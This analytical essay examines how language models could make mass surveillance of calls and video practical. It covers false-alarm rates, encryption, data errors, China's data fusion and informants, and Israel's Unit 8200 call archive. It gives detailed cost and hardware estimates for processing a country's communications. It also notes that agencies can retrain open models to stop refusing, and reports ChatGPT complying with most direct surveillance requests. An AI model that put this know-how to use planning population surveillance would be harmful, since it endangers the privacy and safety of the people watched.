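A keyword search would flag a man who tells his brother that their team will get murdered on Saturday, but a large language model can recognise that they are talking about football. It can also read a month of someone's calls together and notice that the wedding has a caterer and a guest list. Given Zaidan's published reporting as well as his travel records, it could identify an innocent reason for his trips. Language models can therefore remove many of the false alarms that simpler programs raise. In the invented country's table, cutting the false positive rate from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent turns an unmanageable list into a useful one.

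An agency could easily find out whether a model had reached the lower false-alarm rate. Because almost everyone is innocent, it could run the model on a random sample and treat every flag as a mistake, as the NSA did with its 100,000 phones. Finding out whether the flags include any plotters is much harder, because the agency has no direct way to check what someone is planning. A credit card company, by contrast, learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent because customers complain, and it gets thousands of new examples to train its model on. Google's reviewers can look at a flagged image and see what it shows, and police who stop someone after a face-recognition alert can check his identity on the spot.

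If investigators follow a flagged man for a month and find nothing, he may be innocent, he may have given up a plan, or he may have hidden it well. If they arrest him early, they may never learn whether he would have gone through with it. Agencies also keep most of these outcomes secret, so outside researchers cannot collect the cases.

Past plots are the obvious substitute, but they make a weak test. If an agency has recordings of 30 convicted plotters and the model flags 27, its true recall could be anywhere from 73 to 98 per cent because the sample is so small. The 30 are also people who got caught, perhaps because they were careless on the phone, so their recordings are poor evidence of how well the model finds careful plotters. A language model may also recognise famous cases from news reports and court judgments in its training data. Agency staff could avoid that problem by acting out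 invented plots on the phone, but then the test would measure how well the model finds people who talk the way staff imagine plotters talk.

Without reliable examples, it is also hard to tell whether a model has picked up a stereotype. Models that guessed a writer's native language often relied on cultural clichés, and researchers noticed because they knew the right answers. A model looking for plotters could give extra weight to religion or birthplace and write a convincing explanation for each person it flagged, and nobody would have a list of real plotters to check its choices against.

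Language models are the best second check available at scale, because they can read content that metadata programs don't use. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so people with access to other evidence still have to examine the final list.

### States that accept the errors

Commenting on SKYNET, Schneier argued that governments need more accuracy than companies. TechRaptor quoted him as saying that when Google makes a mistake, people see the wrong advertisement, but when a government does, "they kill innocents". This is a reason for governments not to rely on such systems, but it restrains only governments that object to killing or jailing innocent people, or that answer to courts and voters who do.

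False alarms burden a government mainly because someone has to investigate them. In the first example of the invented country, a government that detained all 20,180 people flagged would need no investigators. It would catch 180 of the 200 plotters and lock up 20,000 innocent people. If it also wanted to frighten everyone else, the wrongful arrests might help.

The base rate also protects people much less when a state is hunting for critics instead of terrorists. Suppose one person in twenty in the invented country, or a million people, criticises the government in private. A program with the same 90 per cent recall and 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag 900,000 of them and 19,000 people who had not criticised it, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right. The program would also be easier to test, because the offence is the words themselves, and an official could check the program's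 judgements by reading a sample of messages.

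## Data that is encrypted, missing or wrong

Officials who check a program's judgements by sampling messages can sample only those the state can read. More and more private conversation is encrypted in a way that no interceptor can decode. Some of the data agencies do collect is incomplete or false, and some is held by offices that won't share it.

### What encryption hides

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many services encrypt messages only between the user's phone and the company's server, so the company can read them and a court can order it to hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones of the people talking hold the keys, so the company passes on messages it cannot read.

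Two phones can agree on an encryption key even while an agency records everything they send each other. In a simplified example, both start from two public numbers, 47 and 5. The first phone picks a secret number, 7, multiplies seven 5s together, divides by 47 and sends the remainder, 11. The second phone picks 10 as its secret, does the same and sends 12. Each phone then repeats the calculation with the number it received in place of the 5. Both 12 to the power of 7 and 11 to the power of 10 leave a remainder of 42, which becomes the key. The agency has 47, 5, 11 and 12, but neither secret. It could find the key in this example by trying every possible secret, but real apps use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the key with today's computers.

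An agency has a reason to store encrypted traffic, because a large quantum computer might be able to decrypt it later. According to Feisty Duck's *Messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short*, Apple's and Signal's messaging already uses methods designed to resist quantum computers, but Android's had not yet added them.

Machine learning does not help to read encrypted messages, because it works by finding patterns and good encryption leaves none in the text. A language model can often fill in a garbled word in a transcript from the words around it, but an encrypted message provides no such context.

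No reliable count exists of the share of the world's messages that is end-to-end encrypted, but user numbers give an idea of the scale. WhatsApp, which encrypts personal messages by default, passed 3 billion monthly users in early 2025, a figure that MessengerBot attributes to an earnings call by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Facebook Messenger, which has encrypted personal chats by default since late 2023, has about 1.01 billion users, according to Expanded Ramblings, a site that compiles user statistics. The same site puts China's WeChat, which does not offer end-to-end encryption, at 1.41 billion.

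End-to-end encryption is still spreading. In May 2026 the chat service Discord turned it on for all voice and video calls, which affects more than 150 million users. Apple and Google began testing it for messages between iPhone and Android users sent over RCS, the successor to text messaging. An estimated 4 billion people use those phones, according to the Global Encryption Coalition, a campaign group. But Meta had announced that it would drop end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages on 8 May, a decision the coalition protested.

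### What an agency can still get

Ordinary phone calls and text messages can still be intercepted. Techlore, a privacy website, says that anyone with access to a phone company's equipment can read text messages, and that the companies keep records of calls and messages. It also says that most Telegram users have less privacy than they think, because the app's default chats are not end-to-end encrypted.

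Encryption leaves metadata in place but changes who holds it. When two people talk on WhatsApp, someone tapping the cable can see that a phone exchanged data with Meta's servers, when, and roughly how much, while Meta knows who was talking to whom. An agency that once copied this information from a cable may now have to ask Meta for it or get a court to order its release.

Backups expose a great deal of content. Apple does not encrypt phone backups end to end by default, so it can read the messages stored in them. A user can turn on end-to-end encryption for their own backup, but a copy of each conversation is also in the other person's backup. Suppose one iPhone user in five has turned it on. If people choose independently, both backups are protected in only one conversation in 25, and all five are protected in only one five-person group in 3,125.

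An agency that seizes or hacks a phone can read everything its owner can. A willing participant in a conversation can also share it with the agency. Both methods take effort for each person targeted, so they are practical for known suspects but hard to use on a whole population.

The program that flagged 180 of the invented country's 200 plotters, along with 200 innocent people, would find fewer plotters if some of them used encrypted apps. If 160 plotters moved to these apps while everyone else went on making ordinary calls, the program would find only 36, which is 90 per cent of the remaining 40. It would still flag the 200 innocent people, so its precision would fall from 47 to 15 per cent. If everyone moved to the apps in the same proportion, it would flag 36 plotters and 40 innocent people, and its precision would stay at 47 per cent. In both cases it would miss 164 plotters, and even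 a perfect program reading the same calls would miss 160.

### The call records the NSA had to delete

The NSA's second American call-records programme failed partly because its data was wrong. Congress ended the bulk collection of domestic call records in 2015. *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020) explains that the replacement law let the agency obtain them only in limited ways and under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The NSA gave the court a phone number it had reason to link to terrorism. If the court approved, the phone companies sent the records of that number's calls, and then those of the numbers it had been in contact with.

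Even under this narrower programme, the agency received about 534 million records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets, according to the intelligence agencies' annual transparency report. That is roughly 13 million per target, about what one would expect if two hops reach 25,000 people, as the Stanford researchers estimated, and each person's phone generates some 530 records a year.

In early 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in files from phone companies, some of which had sent records that the agency had no right to receive. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's general counsel, told the *New York Times* that the companies' files on targets had mixed accurate and inaccurate data. The NSA had then sent the numbers in those files back to the companies to request the next hop, meaning those numbers' own call records, and so obtained the records of people with no connection to any target.

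The agency could not separate the good records from the bad, so on 23 May 2018 it began deleting every call record it had acquired under the law since 2015 (NSA, 2018). It said it had dealt with the root cause and rechecked its intelligence reports to make sure they were based on properly obtained records. But documents that the American Civil Liberties Union later obtained described another batch of unauthorised records in October 2018. The agency stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

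By then the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had examined what the programme achieved. The programme had cost $100 million and produced two unique leads, according to the Washington Examiner's *NSA spent $100M on phone surveillance program*. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from the data, and 13 of them contained information the FBI already had. After one of the other two, the FBI vetted someone and took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

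The errors probably don't explain most of that poor result. The programme overlapped with the FBI's own work, as its predecessor had, and a call made through an app leaves no call record at the phone company. But the errors show a problem that analysis can't fix. Suppose a target in the invented country has 40 contacts and the phone company gets two of the numbers wrong. The agency requests the records of all 40 and receives 1,600 second-hop numbers, 80 of which belong to contacts of two strangers. Another 80 that should be on the list are missing. The strangers really made those calls, so their records look exactly like the rest, and a better program would still treat them as part of the target's network.

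Software might have noticed the irregularities sooner than the analysts did, but it could not have corrected them from the NSA's own data. An analyst who doubts a transcript can replay the call, and one who doubts a merged profile can return to the separate records if the agency kept them. The NSA could check its call records only against data held by the phone companies.

### Databases that don't connect

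Sometimes the data is accurate but another office has it. Twelve agencies exchanging records in pairs need 66 arrangements, each with its own format and negotiation. If they all adopt one standard, they need only twelve, one for each agency. Language models reduce the technical work because they can match records that have no common format, but an office may still refuse to share its records.

China is the best-documented case. Chinese officials call the separate data stores "information islands". *Information capacity and social order* (Chen and Greitens, 2022) found that local governments had bought information platforms mainly to connect data they already held rather than to collect more. The platforms also made officials more accountable to one another, since a superior who can look up a district's records can see what the district failed to do. This may be one reason some officials resisted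 them. *Big Data Dreams and Reality in Shenzhen* (2021) examined one of the country's most advanced smart cities and found that old habits of managing data and running offices were at least as hard to overcome as the technical problems.

The police had the same difficulty. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (2025), by a cybersecurity researcher and former journalist in China who uses the pseudonym NetAskari, described a 2018 handbook on police data published by Tsinghua University. Provincial police bureaus were notoriously fragmented, and the handbook set out common formats so that they could eventually share records nationwide. It proposed reducing each person's various identifiers to a single code, so that an officer could search for someone who had no national identity number. But many local officers lacked the training to enter data properly, and the automatic systems did not yet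 connect. After hackers obtained a Shanghai police database in 2022, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, concluded in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that predictive policing in China was still at an early stage and put quantity of data ahead of quality.

More recent evidence suggests that China has made progress in linking data. *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes platforms in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces that combine camera footage with phone numbers, device addresses, WeChat accounts and maps. Weber (2025) wrote in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that officials can now integrate data across whole provinces and even the entire country, but he also called the system corrupt, costly and labour-intensive.

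The most detailed example comes from an exposed website that NetAskari found. It was a demonstration version of a system built for the police in Zhangjiakou, which co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics, and it contained real people's data, including his own. Zheng (2026) reported in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the system combined passport photographs with visitors' train carriage and seat numbers and with pictures from face-recognition gates at ski resorts. It also logged petrol purchases and drew diagrams of who knew whom, based on how often cameras recorded people together.

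This proves that somebody had combined the records of railways, ski resorts and immigration offices, which the earlier research said Chinese officials struggled to do, but not that the police relied on the result. NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* reported that just over 700 foreigners were in the system and that nobody knows whether or how the police used it. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* found the system unstable and apparently no longer maintained.

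Official accounts have the opposite weakness, because they describe systems in use but officials have a reason to flatter them. *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI, cites a 2020 story in a Chinese police newspaper in which Hangzhou's city system recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added the language model DeepSeek to their platforms. ASPI warns that governments and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate what such systems can do, and that some of the capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. It also considers joining and analysing the data at least as hard as collecting it. Together, these sources suggest that integration is well advanced in some cities and for some groups of people, but that coverage of China's 1.4 billion people remains uneven.

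### Surveillance by informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends more on people than on technology. He drew on yearbooks that local governments and police bureaus publish. In an interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he estimated that the state has as many as 15 million active informants, recruited through Communist Party branches, neighbourhood committees and the police. About 1 per cent of the population is on the state's lists of people to watch.

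Pei's figure works out at one informant for every 93 people, slightly more than the one listener per hundred phone users that the invented country would need to hear every call. China can reach that ratio because most informants have other jobs, such as driving taxis or running shops, and few are on the payroll. They report only occasionally, and only about 3 per cent of the largest group's reports concern political enemies such as dissidents. The rest describe the general mood and local troubles. But an informant in a group chat can read every message in it, however well the app encrypts them.

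Pei thinks the technology is easier to evade than the informants, because people don't know which of their colleagues are reporting on them. He adds that cameras need constant cleaning and replacement, and that local governments, which are short of money, pay 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security. But he still thinks the technology makes China's police far more effective than the Stasi, the East German secret police, because they can locate someone who travels from Beijing to Shanghai as soon as the person's phone is on.

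Some evidence suggests that Pei underrates the technology. He said that a mask or a hat can defeat face recognition, but ASPI reports that after the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited people who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer. Police may have traced them through their phones. Pei's yearbooks also mostly date from before Chinese police adopted language models, and they are more likely to record how many people a bureau recruited than how well its software worked.

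Pei's claim about the main weakness holds up better. He says the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. The 2022 protests surprised the government, and Pei attributes part of its slow response to their starting on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and more data would not have shortened that wait.

Pei also thinks that doubling the watched group from 1 to 2 per cent of the population could overwhelm the system. Machine learning could plausibly remove that limit, because following someone already on a list is a matter of looking up a known person. Weber describes a party that wants drones, vehicles and robots to do most of the watching. He still expects ordinary people to remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship.

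### People who know they are being watched

Surveillance changes the behaviour it records. Parete, who interviewed Pei for the China Media Project, connects Pei's sentinel state with self-censorship. A government that wants silence may count this as success, but it loses information. Suppose half of the invented country's million private critics stop criticising the government, even to friends. A program with 90 per cent recall would flag 450,000 people instead of 900,000, and officials could conclude that discontent had halved, although the critics were as discontented as before. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think of him.

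Better software can recover little of what people leave unsaid. It is better at interpreting coded language, especially when many people use the same code. If thousands of internet users replace a banned word with the same harmless one, a language model has thousands of examples from which to work out the meaning. A code that three plotters agreed on in person may appear in only a handful of messages, which make sense if taken literally.

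Some people move sensitive conversations offline, where only cameras and informants can observe them. A sudden silence can itself be a clue, as the altered voices in Yemen were. But people also go quiet because they lose their phones, go into hospital or take holidays. If one person in a thousand does so in a given week, the invented country has 20,000 silences, and its 200 plotters could account for at most 1 per cent of them.

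Machine-written text adds noise even when nobody is trying to evade surveillance. Language models can cheaply produce large numbers of messages, posts and reviews, and companies already sell software that talks to customers on the phone. Suppose the invented country acquires 20 million automated accounts, as many as it has phone users, and the program's false positive rate of 0.001 per cent applies to them too. It flags 200 of the accounts as well as 200 innocent people, and precision falls from 47 to 31 per cent. Many of the accounts would be easy to exclude, since one computer may run thousands of them. If the accounts imitate angry people and the program flags one in a thousand, they add 20,000 false alarms and precision drops below 1 per cent.

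People who rewrite their messages with a language model may remove the habits of grammar and phrasing that help analysts identify the writer. Agencies have not published figures on how much machine-written text they collect or how often it misleads them.

### Which limits are shrinking

Fragmentation is shrinking faster than the other limits, because governments can order their own departments to adopt a common system and software now does more of the matching. But joining databases makes mistakes harder to remove. The NSA could delete its call records because it knew where they were. Once one agency's mistake has passed into other agencies' files, and from there into summaries and profiles, deleting the original record no longer removes the mistake.

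Encryption increasingly limits interception, but a few companies control much of it. Apple could close the largest gap in its encryption by changing a default setting for backups, and Meta made Instagram's messages accessible again with one decision. Encryption therefore constrains a state less when the state has more power over those companies. The Chinese government can require Tencent, which owns WeChat, to hand over users' messages, so most of the country's everyday conversation is available for software to analyse.

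## What it would cost to process everything

Whether a government can analyse every conversation it can read depends partly on the price of computing. AI companies publish what they charge, so outsiders can estimate the cost. An agency that ran its own computers would avoid paying the companies' profit margin, but it would have to pay for engineers and secure buildings.

### A day of phone calls

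At 150 words a minute, the invented country's million hours of daily calls contain 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. On Google Cloud's price list in late 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small older model, costs $0.10 per million tokens, so reading a day's calls once would cost $1,200. Gemini 4 Neon, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $3 per million tokens, which would raise the total to $36,000.

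Transcribing audio costs more than reading text. OpenAI charges between $0.18 and $0.36 for each hour of audio, or between $180,000 and $360,000 a day for a million hours. Its Whisper model is free to download, and other companies run it for less. Cloudflare charges about three cents an hour for *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, or $31,000 a day for the same amount of audio.

An agency could also rent chips and run the software itself. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, timed speech recognisers on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. On long English recordings, Nvidia's Parakeet transcribed 1,000 hours of audio per hour with a word error rate of 10.7 per cent. At that speed, 42 chips could transcribe the whole country's calls. The newer and faster H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions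 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 42 would cost about $2,800 a day. Whisper large-v3 made slightly more errors and was much slower, so it would need about 600 chips, costing about $40,000 a day.

Parakeet handles only 25 languages. Meta's Omnilingual model handles more than 1,600 but is much slower. In a test on short clips in five European languages, it transcribed 21 hours of audio per hour, compared with 1,720 for Parakeet. If a tenth of the invented country spoke a language that only Meta's model covered, their calls would need about 200 chips, and everyone else's would need 38. Recording each side of a call separately reduces errors but would double the amount of audio unless the software skipped the silences.

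Storing the text is cheap. At about four characters per token, a day's transcripts take up 48 gigabytes. OpenAI charges $0.10 a day to store a gigabyte in searchable form, so keeping a year of transcripts searchable would cost about $1,750 a day. Thirty days of audio, compressed to 8 kilobits a second, would fit on half a dozen large hard disks.

The table shows the total daily cost for two sets of choices. The low-cost set uses Parakeet on rented chips and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the high-cost set uses OpenAI's most expensive service for recorded audio and Gemini 4 Neon.

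| Daily cost | Cheap choices | Expensive choices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the calls | $2,800 | $360,000 |
| Reading the transcripts once | $1,200 | $36,000 |
| Writing a 50-token note on each call | $300 | $11,250 |
| Keeping a year of transcripts searchable | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Total | about $6,000 | about $409,000 |
| Total for a year | about $2.2 million | about $150 million |

The choice of transcription service accounts for most of the difference. The length of the model's answers also matters, because companies charge four to six times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads, and they count its reasoning as writing. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens about each of the 15 million calls would add $6,000 a day to the lower total and $225,000 to the higher one.

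Using the models in sequence avoids most of that expense. Suppose Flash-Lite processed everything and passed 1 per cent of the calls to Neon, which used 5,000 reasoning tokens on each. Neon's share would cost about $11,600 a day. But any calls that Flash-Lite wrongly discarded would never reach Neon.

To answer a question it did not foresee, an agency must have the model read the calls again. For the past thirty days of calls, this would cost $36,000 with Flash-Lite and more than $1 million with Neon. The agency can avoid some repeat readings by asking many questions at once, or by having the model list the people, places and topics in each call the first time. Software can then search those lists at almost no cost. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) gives the cost of a query on data already in a table as four cents, and the cost of extracting the same kind of data from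 a month of video from 100 cameras as $380,000.

Human listeners would cost far more than either total. At $30,000 a year each, the 200,000 listeners would cost $6 billion a year, about 40 times as much as the expensive choices and 2,700 times as much as the cheap ones. Commercial transcribers charge even more. *Best Speech-to-Text API Comparison 2026* lists human transcription at $1.99 a minute, which would come to $119 million a day. The human transcripts would be better, especially in dialects that software handles badly.

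### A day of video

Google counts each second of video as 258 tokens when it samples one frame a second. The invented country's 500,000 street cameras would therefore produce about 11 trillion tokens a day, more than 900 times as many as the calls. At $0.10 per million tokens, processing each day's footage once would cost $1.1 million, or about $400 million a year.

Using Gemini 4 Neon would cost $12 billion a year. Hiring 375,000 people to watch the screens, at $30,000 each, would cost $11.25 billion.

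Most footage shows nothing of interest, so a state could reduce the cost in several ways. Software could skip the seconds in which nothing moves. It could also run a small detector on every sampled frame, join the detections into tracks, and send one picture of each person or vehicle to the expensive model. The table is based on the assumptions that something moves a tenth of the time and that 1,000 people and vehicles pass each camera a day.

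| What the model looks at | Tokens a day | Daily cost at $0.10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One frame a second | 11 trillion | $1.1 million |
| One frame every ten seconds | 1.1 trillion | $110,000 |
| One frame a second, only during movement | 1.1 trillion | $110,000 |
| One picture per person or vehicle | 129 billion | $13,000 |

The last method also requires a detector. If one rented H100 could check 1,000 frames a second, the network would need 500 of them, at about $33,000 a day. The method's total cost would still be only about $17 million a year. The agency could use the savings to analyse images in more detail. A 258-token frame is coarse, whereas Google counts 1,290 tokens for an image 1,024 pixels square. At that level of detail, one picture of each passer-by would cost about $65,000 a day, and one frame a second from every camera would cost $5.6 million a day.

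All these shortcuts lose information. Sampling every ten seconds would miss most two-second handovers, and a detector that failed to notice a person on the ground would not pass the picture on. Sampling works well for estimating how many cars use a road, because errors tend to average out, but it is poor for finding one particular car. Kang reports that sampling, cheaper models and better use of hardware have together cut the cost of some queries by orders of magnitude.

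Other estimates of the cost of video differ mostly because they use different sampling rates and prices. Kang's $380,000 comes from a table he first published in 2022 and works out at $3,800 per camera per month. At $0.10 per million tokens, viewing one frame a second costs about $68 per camera per month. Kang's figure probably covers every frame, which would explain part of the difference. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and the same price. He arrives at about $30 billion a year, or roughly $315 per camera. On his assumptions, the invented country would pay $158 million a year.

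Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, so the American bill would be $300 million two years later. Kang's figures for text suggest a slower fall. In his 2022 table, processing Wikipedia with a commercial model cost $300,000. The English Wikipedia has roughly half as many words as the invented country speaks in a day, so Flash-Lite could process it for about $600. That is a 500-fold fall in four years, or nearly fivefold a year. The newer models are also much better, so the price of matching 2022's ability has fallen even further.

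American homeowners' associations, among Flock's first customers, paid $2,000 to $3,000 a year for each camera, according to a16z's *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*. Analysing one frame a second would cost about $800 a year per camera, so a state that can afford the cameras can probably afford the software. Stanley points out that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch in places where almost nothing happens, but at these prices a government could have software watch those places.

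### The people who check the flags

If software flagged 0.01 per cent of the country's calls, twenty listeners could get through the resulting 100 hours of audio a day, but someone would then have to investigate the calls they found suspicious. Suppose the listeners pass on one call in ten, and an investigator spends two working days on each caller, enough to hear a month of the person's calls and look through official records. The table shows how many staff the agency would need at different flagging rates, without allowing for days off.

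| Share of calls flagged | Calls flagged a day | Listeners | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,500 | 20 | 300 |

At the lowest rate, the 320 staff, paid $30,000 each, would cost $9.6 million a year, more than four times the cheap total for transcribing and reading every call. If one caller in ten still looked dangerous after two days, the agency would open 15 full investigations a day. If each lasted a month, 450 would be open at any time, comparable to MI5's entire international terrorism caseload.

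A better model would shorten this queue if it raised fewer false alarms, but cheaper software would not. A better model could also gather the records an investigator needs, though somebody would still have to question the suspect, follow him or take the case to court.

American banks report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which receives about 4 million reports a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If the average report ran to 2,000 tokens, Flash-Lite could read a year's worth for $800. Unread reports still have consequences because immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. An agency could use flagged calls in the same way, keeping them on file until the caller applied for a job or crossed a border.

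A government could also let software act on the flags without anyone checking them, for example by freezing a bank account or refusing to sell someone a train ticket. It would then need staff mainly to handle complaints, if it accepted them.

### Who can run the models

Companies that host models can refuse to help with surveillance, but they do so inconsistently. ChatGPT complied with 33 of Hussain's 55 direct requests for surveillance help. It treated requests to design a monitoring system, profile a person or write tracking code as routine technical work. One request was for a system that could recognise faces in 500 camera feeds at once, which a stadium owner might also ask for. A company can still close a customer's account, and an intelligence agency may not want to send its intercepts to a foreign firm.

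Open-weight models remove both obstacles. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately. An agency can also train them to stop refusing requests, or retrain them on its own recordings. Retraining on its own recordings greatly reduced GCHQ's transcription errors. Of the 86 speech recognisers that Srivastav and colleagues compared, 74 were open. OpenRouter's *Best Speech-to-Text and Transcription Models* lists newer ones, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which covers 40 languages, labels the speakers and can translate what they say.

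Open models can read transcripts nearly as well as the cheaper commercial ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone use its V4 Flash model free of charge. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the model scored 50 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out computing power, reports that two Nvidia H200 chips can run it.

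Two chips could not keep up with a whole country, but about 50 could. Doubleword charges $0.05 per million tokens to run V4 Flash on jobs that can wait a day, so reading one day of the invented country's calls would cost $600, enough to rent about nine H100s for a day. Unless Doubleword sells below cost, about nine chips can therefore do the reading. Transcription would take another 42, and renting all of them would cost $1.2 million a year. The minority language would raise the number of chips to nearly 250. A police force or a large company could afford either number, and poor states can also run surveillance software on their own premises, as Mali does.

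Video needs far more hardware. DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash can read images, and DeepInfra says it uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each token it reads, which keeps the cost down. But the whole model must be held in memory, which takes a server with eight chips. At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.15 per million tokens, analysing one frame per second from every camera would cost $1.7 million a day, enough to rent about 25,000 H100s. Sending the model one picture per passer-by would take about 300 H100s, plus the 500 for the detector. Many governments could obtain 800 advanced chips for this purpose, but few could obtain 25,000.

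Patel argues that open models will soon make the AI companies' refusals irrelevant. He expects that by 2028 at the latest, an open model will be able to do any surveillance work that the best models of early 2027 can do. Open models can already do much of the work of transcribing and sorting calls. The strongest commercial models may keep an advantage in the harder task of judging whether a flagged person is dangerous, although an agency has no good way to measure that advantage. Patel still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon. He argues that once surveillance is cheap, the main thing preventing it is a shared expectation that the government will not do it, and a company's refusal helps establish that expectation.

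## Governments known to have used machine learning on surveillance data

Governments that can afford to process everything they collect do not necessarily do so, and agencies rarely say what software they use. Most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from journalists with sources inside an agency, or from AI companies that found security officials among their customers.

### Israel's store of Palestinian calls

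Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the NSA. Israel controls the phone infrastructure in Gaza and the West Bank and has long intercepted Palestinians' calls. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was keeping a vast archive of these calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, wrote that Microsoft had developed a customised version of Azure for the purpose. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft files and unnamed sources, some of them in the unit.

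Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it stored millions of calls a day from much of the population and usually kept the audio for about a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. By the National Research Council's test, this was a change from targeted to bulk collection.

Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* gives a total of more than 200 million hours of audio between 2022 and July 2025. Over three years, that is about 180,000 hours a day, or 2.7 million four-minute calls, which fits the reports of millions of calls a day. If the unit deleted recordings after a month, it can't have held all of this audio at once, because that would require more than an hour of new audio a day for every Palestinian in the two territories. The figure is therefore either a running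 total or a measure of storage space that also held other data. The "million calls an hour" in the headlines is about nine times the average, so it was probably a peak capacity.

Listening to 180,000 hours of calls a day would take 36,000 Arabic speakers working five-hour shifts. The store was useful without them because officers could look up a person and play back old calls. In extracts from the *Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, three members of the unit said the store had helped to prepare deadly air strikes. Others said the army had used the calls to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them after the fact, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025).

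Playing back calls doesn't require machine learning, and most of the evidence that software also analysed them comes from an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. The AP found that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process material from mass surveillance, and that staff could compare the results with the army's own AI targeting systems.

Microsoft's first review, in May 2025, found no breach of its terms. After the *Guardian*'s August story, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, noting that its terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, this included information about the Israeli defence ministry's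 use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

Investigators in Microsoft's inquiry did not open the ministry's files, because the company does not look at customers' content in such inquiries. They relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records can show that the ministry was buying storage in the country where, according to the leaked files, much of the unit's data was held, but not what the recordings contained or what the AI services did with them. The evidence on those points still comes from the reporters' sources.

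Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts. The company will also review how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Those governments' secrecy laws may prevent such employees from telling Microsoft what a customer is doing.

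The cut-off may not have changed much in practice. Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The company still sells software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to the ministry.

### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

Five months before the Azure story, the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed this, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. An intelligence officer who said he led the project had already described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. The training material included phone conversations and text messages, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli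 military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

One source put the training data at 100 billion words, obtained partly through surveillance. At 150 words a minute, that is about 11 million hours of speech. The call store would take in that much in two months at the rate estimated above. Unlike almost anyone else, the unit therefore had no serious difficulty collecting enough speech.

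The unit wanted its own model partly because OpenAI had refused it direct access to the model behind ChatGPT and would not allow its use inside the army's offline system. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure. The other reason, according to the officer, was that existing models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects people speak at home, a weakness speech recognisers share. Progress was slow until the Gaza war began in October 2023, when the army called up reservists who built language models in their civilian jobs. The head of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project as reservists.

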